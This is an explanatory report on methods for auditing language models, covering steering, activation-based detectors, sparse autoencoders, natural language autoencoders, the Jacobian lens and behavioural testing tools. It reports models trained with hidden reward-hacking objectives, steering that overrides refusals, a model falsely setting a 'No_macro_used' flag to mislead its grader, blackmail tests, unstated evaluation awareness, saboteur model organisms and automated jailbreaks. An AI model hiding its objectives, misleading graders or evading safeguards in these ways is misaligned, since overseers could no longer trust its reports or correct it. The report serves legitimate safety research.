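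The same vectors can serve as detectors. The team measured how far an activation lay along the vectors at every layer, then trained a final predictor on those measurements. They compared the detectors with GPT-4o, which read and judged the same text. The table gives F1 scores for six of their seven benchmarks. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. The activations came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama for the hallucination benchmarks and a 70-billion-parameter Llama for the others.

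| Benchmark | What it tests | Best detector using activations | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Hallucinations | 0.939 | 0.661 |
| FAVA | Hallucinations | 0.652 | 0.660 |
| HaluEval-Wild | Types of question that invite hallucination | 0.674 | 0.404 |
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests | 0.850 | 0.127 |
| ToxicChat | Toxic content | 0.754 | 0.544 |
| TruthGen | Untruthful answers | 0.909 | 0.899 |

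These results make a good case for using activations to classify text with little compute, but the comparison favoured the detectors because they had trained on labelled examples from the benchmarks, whereas GPT-4o had only a prompt. On ToxicChat, an ordinary text classifier trained for that benchmark scored 0.772, slightly better than any activation-based detector. Simple linear regression, applied at each layer and then across layers, came close to RFM on most benchmarks and gave the best activation-based score on ToxicChat.

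The detectors also judged text that the benchmarks supplied. A Llama model's activations can reveal that a passage is toxic or false because the model comprehends text well. These benchmarks barely test whether the activations would reveal that the model itself was deceiving someone.

### What a successful or failed push shows

An auditor would often be wrong to conclude that a model lacks a concept because strengthening it has no effect, as Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They repeated the 512-concept test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and varied which token supplied the activations. They chose from four formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, just before the model's reply. With the token that the *Science* paper used, steering worked for 49% of the concepts.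 For fears it worked about 10% of the time, but using a token two places earlier raised this to 75%. For moods the original token did better, at 99% compared with 73% for the earlier one.

They picked, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the instruction about the concept, which raised the overall rate to 78%. They then replaced the labels of 1 with a measure of that attention, which gave less weight to prompts where the instruction had little effect and raised the rate to more than 90%. An auditor who had used the earlier method to look for 512 dangerous concepts would have wrongly cleared the model of more than 200 of them.

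Models may also become harder to steer. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, notes that Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, can already recover from steering to some extent, and predicts that later models will do so better. The *Science* team, however, observed that newer and larger models were more steerable. An auditor therefore needs to know how reliably steering works on a particular model before interpreting a failure.

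Successful steering can also mislead. In one *Science* example, a steered model described a photograph of the Earth as part of a NASA plot to hide that the planet is flat. But the training prompts for a persona instruct the model to play that persona, so the vector may be little more than an instruction to keep playing it. Any model trained on a wide range of text can write like a conspiracy theorist, and most developers would want it to have that ability, at least for fiction.

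The results on refusal are more worrying because steering overrode a safeguard. When steering weakened refusal, a model gave advice on using cocaine and produced Social Security numbers. *Aggregate and conquer* reported that ten numbers in a row passed online validity checks, whereas UC San Diego said it was unclear whether they were real. A number can pass such a check even if the model hasn't memorised it, so somebody still has to investigate the output before calling it a leak.

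### A catalogue of safety features

Auditors who write their own list of concepts can include only the ones they think of. The Safe-SAIL project tried to draw up a list from the model itself. Weng and colleagues trained SAEs at five depths of a small Qwen model and wrote pairs of queries, one involving a risky subject and the other reworded to leave it out. They kept the features that were often active for the risky version and seldom for the other, which gave them their 1,758 safety features. Some are quite specific. The 309 features for pornography include separate ones for web addresses, slang and age ratings.

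The total depends heavily on the SAEs. At one layer, the team varied where the SAE took its input and how many features could be active at once, and the number of safety features ranged from none to 1,160. So the total of 1,758 may be far from the number of safety concepts the model uses. The catalogue also has gaps within the subjects it covers. Three features for adult websites were active for most of the 20 sites the team tried, but barely active for OnlyFans, even though the model identified it as an adult site. Deception, privacy and self-replication are missing altogether, and the team suggests adding them.

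The catalogue's most useful result comes from a request about the sexual exploitation of a child, made in English and in Hindi. In English, features for the individual words were active in the early layers, features for trafficking and abuse followed in the middle layers, and the model refused. In Hindi, the early features still included one for sexual terms, but one trafficking feature fell from 0.62 to zero and another from 0.47 to 0.18, and the model did not refuse. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model had failed to form the concept of exploitation in Hindi.

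A tester could have found this failure by translating the question, without access to the model's internals. The features add a possible cause, which the developer could test by strengthening the trafficking features during the Hindi request. If the refusal returned, the explanation would look much stronger. The team has steered only a small set of features so far. The outputs changed as the labels suggested, but the evidence for most of the catalogue is correlational.

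### Measuring how small a push is enough

A large enough change to a model's activations could probably make any model misbehave. It is more informative to measure how small a change will do it. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, proposed a Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) for this purpose:

LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

Here y is the model's normal reply, δ is a vector added to its activations at one layer, y′ is the reply that follows, and S is a harmlessness score from a separate model. An optimiser searches within a size limit for the δ most likely to make the model comply. If harmlessness falls by 1.5 with a δ of length 1.72, the logarithm is 1 and LVS is 1.5. If the same fall takes a δ of length 6.39, the logarithm is 2 and LVS is 0.75. The model's overall score is the median over a set of harmful prompts. A model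 that complies without any δ scores close to zero because its harmlessness can hardly fall further, so LVS is meaningless without ordinary tests alongside it.

To test whether such measurements reveal anything that ordinary tests miss, the team made model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. They trained a "dissociated" version of each of three small open models. These versions refuse in normal use but comply when a small, fixed vector is added to their activations at one middle layer. Each pair of figures in the table lists the original model first and the dissociated one second.

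| Measurement | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with direct harmful requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Compliance under an optimised push | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Compliance when steered towards harm | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
| LVS | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |

The dissociated models look slightly safer than the originals when tested with direct requests, but they are much weaker when pushed internally. Random pushes of the same size as the optimised ones produced compliance at most 12% of the time, so the difference isn't just a general sensitivity to disturbance. Further training on harmful examples also eroded the dissociated models' refusals sooner.

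The steering row is weak evidence because it uses the same direction that the team trained the models to respond to. The optimised push is better evidence because the optimiser was not given that direction. LVS is based on only 24 prompts, and on Qwen the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can't certify a model's internal robustness, even with a probe. The claim about probes goes further than their experiment supports. They trained their probe to distinguish refusals from harmful replies using activations from the reply, and it did this almost perfectly on both versions of each model. But the versions differed visibly at the last token of the prompt, where the dissociated model's middle layers resembled those of an openly harmful model. A probe trained there might have detected the problem. Building one would require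 a harmful version of the model for comparison, which a developer could train.

The behavioural tests also used only 15 simple jailbreak prompts (prompts worded to get around a refusal). The dissociated Llama complied with five and the original with none. The team attributed this to chance, partly because Gemma showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. But a larger set of jailbreaks might have exposed the dissociated Llama without any access to its activations.

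The team also applied their measurements to five publicly released models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, four of them with safety training. Only one of the four, Qwen2.5-7B, responded more to a small push towards harm than to a random one, complying with 16 of 60 requests after the harmful push and 8 after the random one. A Llama model that its developers had hardened against internal manipulation did not respond to any of the interventions. The dissociated models therefore show that an extreme gap between behaviour and internal robustness is possible, but not that it is common.

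### Whether a real input can reach a steered failure

Radhakrishnan recommends steering partly because it can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot". This is also the main objection to using steering in an audit. If no prompt can put the model into the steered state, users who can only send prompts may never encounter the failures that steering reveals.

The objection is weak for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can change its activations, so a malicious user can cause the same failures that steering does. The objection matters for models that people can reach only through a chat window or an API. The *Science* team could not test its method on these closed models, such as Claude.

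*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) formalizes the objection by proving that, under its assumptions, steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce exactly. A rough count makes this plausible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, which is a finite number, whereas a vector of real numbers can vary continuously. If adding a vector to an activation gave exactly the activation that some prompt produces, it would be a coincidence.

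But a prompt only has to come close enough to the steered activation to cause the same behaviour. Jiang and colleagues' optimiser found effective pushes without access to the trained direction, which suggests that harmful replies come from a region of activation space rather than a single point. The proof does not settle whether prompts can reach such a region, and the paper leaves the distance between steered and natural activations to future work.

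Two experiments suggest that internal and external weaknesses are related. In the first, Jiang and colleagues ran an automated search for text that, when added to a harmful request, would make a model comply. The search succeeded on 13 of 25 requests for the dissociated Llama and on 4 of 25 for the original. When it reached its target wording, it typically took 21 steps on the dissociated model and 166 on the original. The search needs access to the model's internals, but it produces text that anyone could type. Of these two models, the one that was easier to manipulate internally was therefore also easier to attack through its input. The team did not repeat the experiment on Gemma or Qwen.

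The second, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), covers more methods. It tested models trained to remove harmful capabilities, using five input attacks and six internal attacks, which altered activations or weights. The success of the internal attacks predicted the success of input attacks that the researchers had held back, though the estimates tended to be too high. A few underlying factors explained most of a model's resistance to all the attacks, which may be why one kind could predict another. If this holds for other models, a low success rate for internal attacks suggests that prompts are also unlikely to succeed. A high rate is harder to interpret, because it sometimes points to input attacks that don't exist. The rate also describes the model as a whole, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular failure produced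 by steering has a matching prompt.

To judge whether a failure found by steering matters, the auditor could compare the steered score with the scores that real prompts produce. Suppose that ordinary conversations and known jailbreaks score between −3 and 4 along a refusal vector. A failure that appears when steering lowers the score to −2 deserves attention, since real prompts also score that low, but one that appears only at −30 probably doesn't. This check can still mislead, because an activation with a normal score along one direction may be unlike any natural activation in the thousands of others. The auditor would then have to search for text that produces both a similar activation and the same failure. Finding it would show that the failure can happen without steering, but failing to find it wouldn't rule that out, since nobody can try every prompt.

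To justify using such scores more widely, researchers would need to test them on many models. They could measure each model's LVS, give independent red-teamers a fixed amount of time and access only through a text box, and count the successful attacks. LVS would be worth using only if it predicted those attacks better than the developers' existing behavioural tests did.

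## The case for reading a model's internal states during an audit

Steering shows what a model can be made to do by altering its activations, but an auditor may care more about what the model represents in ordinary use and leaves out of its answers. The main argument for reading internal states is that the same answer can have different causes. In one of Anthropic's tests, an assistant learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. A model might decline to blackmail Kyle because its training has made it treat blackmail as wrong, or only because it has recognised a test. The transcripts could be identical, but a model that had only recognised the test might act differently towards a real engineer. If the activations differ, an auditor who can read them has a chance of telling the two cases apart.

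### A blind audit of a model with a planted objective

Testing whether auditors can detect a concealed objective requires a model that is known to have one. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made such a model and gave it to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025).

The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are networks that imitate human judgement. Developers use these scores to train chat assistants. Reward models make mistakes, which an assistant could learn to exploit. The researchers invented 52 mistakes of this kind, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented the mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never admit why. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours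 have nothing in common except that they were described in the documents as earning high scores, so this is good evidence that the model had acquired a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

Three of the four teams could search a sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, the researchers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours, then asked for its cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with data succeeded. The key step was finding the small set of documents about reward models' mistakes. A team could then get the whole list of behaviours by reading the documents or by asking the model what it knew about the subject. Access to data therefore seems to have mattered most, though Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. A real model's misbehaviour may also not come from a small set of documents.

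Ordinary questioning gave the teams useful clues. They noticed odd replies, such as a sushi recipe with chocolate in it. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors began its reply with a fake private note about what not to mention, it sometimes continued the note with an instruction to avoid mentioning reward models. The researchers also had the model write both sides of a conversation, and it revealed more when writing as the user, probably because its training in secrecy covered only the assistant's replies.

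The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and one researcher needed only 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features and found one for reward models' mistakes. The same sentence worked equally well as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, so the SAE result does not show that anyone needed to look inside the model.

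The SAE did better than searching the training data when the auditor started from a behaviour. Searching the data with a chocolate omelette recipe found only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote that recipe represented reward models' mistakes. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Searching the training data can't show that a document caused a behaviour.

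### Turning activations into text

An auditor using an SAE has to work out what each feature means, whereas a natural language autoencoder explains a model's activations in text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and tested it on several of Anthropic's Claude models.

An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under audit. The verbaliser receives one activation, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should suffer. With h for the original activation, z for the description and R(z) for the reconstruction, training tries to reduce the reconstruction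 loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Their average is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.3) and (−0.6, −0.3), each squared error is 0.25 and the FVE is 0.75. Always guessing the average would score 0. In this example the descriptions preserve the first number perfectly and lose most of the second, so an FVE of 0.75 leaves room for some properties to go missing.

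At first the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore began with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be considering at each point. The verbaliser learned to produce the summary from the final token's activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the verbaliser wrote new descriptions and received a higher reward when the reconstructed activation was closer to the original. The reconstructor continued to train on the same descriptions, and by the end FVE had reached 0.6 to 0.8.

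The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle have developed a private code. Some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

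The team also tested whether the concepts in the descriptions affect what the target model writes. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but it shows that the plan in the description was connected to what the model wrote next. The descriptions also contain invented details, so the team relies more on themes that recur across several tokens.

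### Faults traced during the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not cause the switch. In five transcripts that the team then examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

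The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from slight clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that its training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. This is probably the best evidence that NLAs are useful in practice, because their descriptions led to a specific prediction that the team could check without an NLA. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test the cause more directly.

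Another fault appeared when the team gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's output indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

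They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it later outweighed a feature for the tool's 492. This is good evidence for the explanation of where 491 came from. The conclusion about intent is less secure because it depends on deception not appearing in a few descriptions.

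In a third case, NLAs helped to interpret behaviour that was already suspicious. During training, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used a macro in a program after being told not to, then added a line setting "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions referred to misleading the grader, which the model had not mentioned in its output. Someone reading the code carefully could have spotted the false line, but might have thought it was a careless mistake.

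### Evaluation awareness that a model does not state

In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes declined without writing anything that suggested it had recognised a test. One NLA description from such a transcript read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, generated a description for each and had a grading model look for references to being tested. They counted the model as aware of the test in a transcript if any of the descriptions contained such a reference. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

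Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a model's internal states to measure its awareness of being tested on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability tests. The measured rate of awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. In ordinary use of Claude.ai, it was below 1%.

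For comparison, the team also tested 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic. The grader flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations, and the team treated this as the approximate false-alarm rate. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 14%. The 26% for SWE-bench Verified is clearly higher than that, but an evaluation that only just passed 5% may be no different from ordinary coding.

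The percentages also depend on how many tokens the team sampled. If the tokens were independent, reading 100 per transcript instead of 50 would raise a rate of 26% to about 45%. The 26% is therefore useful mainly for comparing sets of transcripts, and not as a measure of how often the model believed it was being tested. Sampling can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled from a reply of several thousand rarely came from the relevant passage.

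Nobody can check these measurements against what the model really represented, so the team changed conditions in ways that ought to affect its awareness. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the NLA's measurement in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested. The team also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences could be due to chance. These results make it likely that NLAs detect something closely related to evaluation awareness.

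A tester could instead ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the question might prompt the model to put clues together for the first time, and that a deceptive model could lie. They suggest that a verbaliser may be more honest because its training rewards complete descriptions, but this is speculation. The results do show that a model's failure to mention suspicion is poor evidence that it thought the situation was real.

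### Finding a cause without the training data

In the original auditing game, the team without training data failed, so it was unclear whether reading a model's internals could ever replace the data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) turned the game into a test for investigator agents, which are language models that audit another model using a given set of tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a version of this test with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the published game. The agent won if its report established that the target model knew about reward models' supposed mistakes and was exploiting them.

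| Training data the agent could search | Result without an NLA | Effect of an NLA | Effect of an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of the time | Raised wins to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | Better than with all the data | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Worse than with pretraining data only | Raised wins | No reliable gain |

When the agent won without data, it typically asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read NLA descriptions that linked it to known biases in reward models. The team had not trained the NLA on the invented documents, but the NLA began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained some of what the target had learned. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented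 documents. SAEs may therefore fail at this task mainly when their training data lacks the crucial concept, and an auditor of a real model should expect it to be missing.

More data sometimes made the agent worse. When it could search all the training data, it looked mostly at the later stages, where it expected misalignment to originate, but the incriminating documents were in the pretraining data. When it had only the pretraining data, it searched for "reward model", found the documents almost at once and barely needed an NLA.

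A win rate of 12 to 15% is at least four times the rate without NLAs, but about six audits in seven still failed. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, ten audits would have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, but the developer would then have to work out which of the ten was correct. Success also depended on the NLA reading a suitable layer. The team also added a clause to the marking scheme because they thought the earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable, but it may have favoured NLAs.

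NLAs did not significantly increase the number of quirks that the agents found. An agent can start from a single quirk and look for its cause, but to find more quirks it has to think of requests that bring them out. An auditor who knows that a model exploits reward models' mistakes still doesn't know that one supposed mistake concerns chocolate and another concerns advice to see a doctor. The human teams turned the cause into a complete list only by reading the documents or questioning the model about them.

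Knowing the cause mainly helps a developer decide what to fix. A developer who knew only about the quirks might train the model to stop adding chocolate to recipes, which would leave the objective in place. Knowing the cause would let them look for the documents responsible and expect misbehaviour in areas nobody had tested, as happened with the five behaviours the researchers never trained. But NLAs added little in this test if the developer mainly wants to know how many harmful behaviours are left. Many models will also have weaknesses with no common cause.

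### Asking questions about activations

An NLA describes whatever its verbaliser picks out, but an auditor can ask an activation oracle about something specific, such as whether a model is keeping a secret. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. The training set had about a million examples, made up of questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The reinforcement learning stage alone of an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took nearly 600 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for a day and a half).

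The team tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one set, each model gives hints about a word, as in the game Taboo, but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For models that followed a concealed instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The best black-box method was to begin the user's next message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret but did worse on the third.

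An oracle might answer questions by reconstructing the text around an activation, a problem called text inversion. Anyone reading the transcript could then do just as well. Secrets stored in the weights make a better test because they do not appear in the text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, addressed the problem by training oracles on questions that are hard to answer from the preceding text. This and several smaller changes raised the score on their set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

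Bauer and colleagues also found that how an auditor uses an oracle makes a large difference. One of the original oracles was right only half the time when asked whether a model was being sycophantic, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its relative confidence in "Yes" was much more informative, ranking a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. For open questions, the team suggests asking repeatedly. On the Taboo models, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases.

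Oracles are less useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to ask. An auditor investigating the Russian reply probably wouldn't have asked whether the model had already taken the user for a Russian speaker before the word "vodka". A question can also suggest its own answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a theme that an NLA produces unprompted. Bauer and colleagues expect NLA training to become a better first stage for oracles, so the two methods may end up combined.

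An auditor will often receive a fine-tuned version of a model that already has an NLA. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs for four open models worked without retraining on twelve Taboo versions of those models, which were fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word. The NLAs named the word at 14 to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to an NLA, which revealed the secret word for most of their Taboo models. However, because Taboo models are meant to give hints, they may be easier to read than a model that has learned to avoid the subject altogether.

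### The Jacobian lens

An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token is impractically slow for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens takes much less compute but gives only a list of single words. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), another Anthropic paper.

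The method starts by calculating how a small change to an activation at one layer would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. These effects form a matrix called the Jacobian. Averaging it over many tokens in 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, the auditor computes

scores = W · norm(Jh)

where norm rescales the vector and W is the model's own matrix for turning a final activation into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging matters because the effect in any one prompt depends heavily on what the model is about to write there. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, and its readings are often uninterpretable in earlier layers.

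In one demonstration, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The lens's top word at several layers was "orange". In another, the model had to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When the team replaced the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The vectors therefore affect what the model reports.

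The team also applied the lens to the blackmail test. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the top words included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The team then removed the vectors for 28 words and word fragments related to artificial situations. The share of replies in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Recognising the test had therefore prevented some bad behaviour, although the model still declined in the other 167 cases, usually on ethical grounds. As with steering, these results come from a model with altered activations.

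For the sycophantic model from the auditing game, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of replies, even when the question was as neutral as 17 times 23. Neither word ever appeared for a version without the planted objective, and neither appeared when the logit lens was used on the sycophantic model. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

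A second model organism had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, the lens's top words for this model included "fake", "secretly" and "trick", which rarely appeared for a normal model. But the signal was already strong after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The lens may have detected what the model had read about, not only what it was inclined to do.

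Gurnee and colleagues compared the tools directly by giving an investigator agent six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and eighteen claims to check. On four transcripts, the agent scored about as well with the lens as with an NLA. It did worse with the lens on the Russian reply, scoring 6.0 out of 10 against 9.9, because the lens showed no Russian words before "vodka". It also did worse on a transcript in which the model had followed a hidden reward, scoring 4.5 against 10.0. The comparison favours the NLA, since the correct answers came from the earlier NLA study. But the "champagne" experiment independently suggests that the NLA was right about the Russian reply and the lens missed something.

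Researchers elsewhere have found the lens practical. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls it a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, and *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that monitoring a small set of words adds almost no overhead to text generation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) described an improved version that groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

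The lens is limited to single words, so a concept such as prompt injection appears as two separate words, and a list containing "fake" does not show what the model represents as fake. The lens also captures no more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that models can do routine processing outside the part it captures, and they warn that a sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not show up in the lens at all.

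## The case for relying on behavioural tests

The main reason to keep behaviour as the primary test is that a model harms people through its outputs, and those outputs can reveal misbehaviour that never shows up in the Jacobian lens. If an agent deletes a company's test data, the damage comes from the command it ran, whatever its activations looked like.

A behavioural failure also comes with the input that caused it. The developer can run that input again to confirm the failure, then use it after retraining to check the fix. Internal findings, such as an NLA description or a failure produced by steering, are harder to confirm.

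Behavioural tests don't require access to a model's internals, so an outside tester can run the same tests on models from competing developers. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, one of them a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it had chances to sabotage safety research. The testers were able to test all four models even though they could read the full written reasoning of only the Claude models.

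The last argument is that automated testers improve as language models do. A better model can write more convincing scenarios and invent more attacks, so each generation can help test the next. This advantage isn't unique to behavioural testing, since investigator agents can also use internal tools. But an SAE or an NLA usually has to be trained for each new model, whereas a behavioural tester can test it immediately.

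### How an automated audit works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to audit another. A person writes a short seed instruction, such as "find out whether the model will hide an accounting error if its manager asks", and an auditor model turns it into a scenario. The auditor writes the target model's system prompt, sends messages as the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls, such as the contents of the company's ledger. It adapts to each reply, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on dimensions such as deception and unprompted sabotage, so that people can review the worst cases first.

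With Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, the tester describes a trait, such as flattery, instead of a scenario. Bloom then generates many situations that might bring out the trait, runs them with simulated users and tools, and has a judge score how strongly the trait appears. Petri is therefore better for discovering what might be wrong with a model, while Bloom is better for measuring a known problem.

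Because these tools hold whole conversations, they can find behaviour that a list of single questions would miss. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier red-teaming agent that found an odd example in Claude Opus 4. After enough turns of conversation with another copy of itself, the model very often began to express spiritual bliss.

### Automated attackers and bug bounties

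Other automated testers try to break a model's safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests, and runs bug bounties that pay people to get past them. In October 2026 it compared the best bounty entries with the results of an automated system on eight challenges about biological weapons, each against three generations of classifiers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026), the system beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

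Anthropic later named the system Anvil. It runs on Claude, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The article reports that human testers in one bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. Anvil also got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of cybersecurity task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each.

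These results strongly support the claim that automated testers improve with the models behind them. The jailbreaks are also easy to verify by trying them again. But the results show only that Anvil finds worse flaws than people do, not how many flaws it misses. They also concern barriers against malicious users. Finding a model's concealed objective is a different problem, because the tester has to work out what the model is trying to do.

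### A blind test with three saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's usual audit would catch a model that was trying to sabotage the company. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. They told the model to sabotage that work, let it plan in a private scratchpad and recorded its replies. Then they removed the instruction and the scratchpad and trained the model on what remained, so that it learned to sabotage without being told to.

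They made three saboteurs this way. One was trained on examples from a model told to do as much damage as possible, and the other two on examples from a model told to be subtle. One of those two was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. Two benign models served as decoys.

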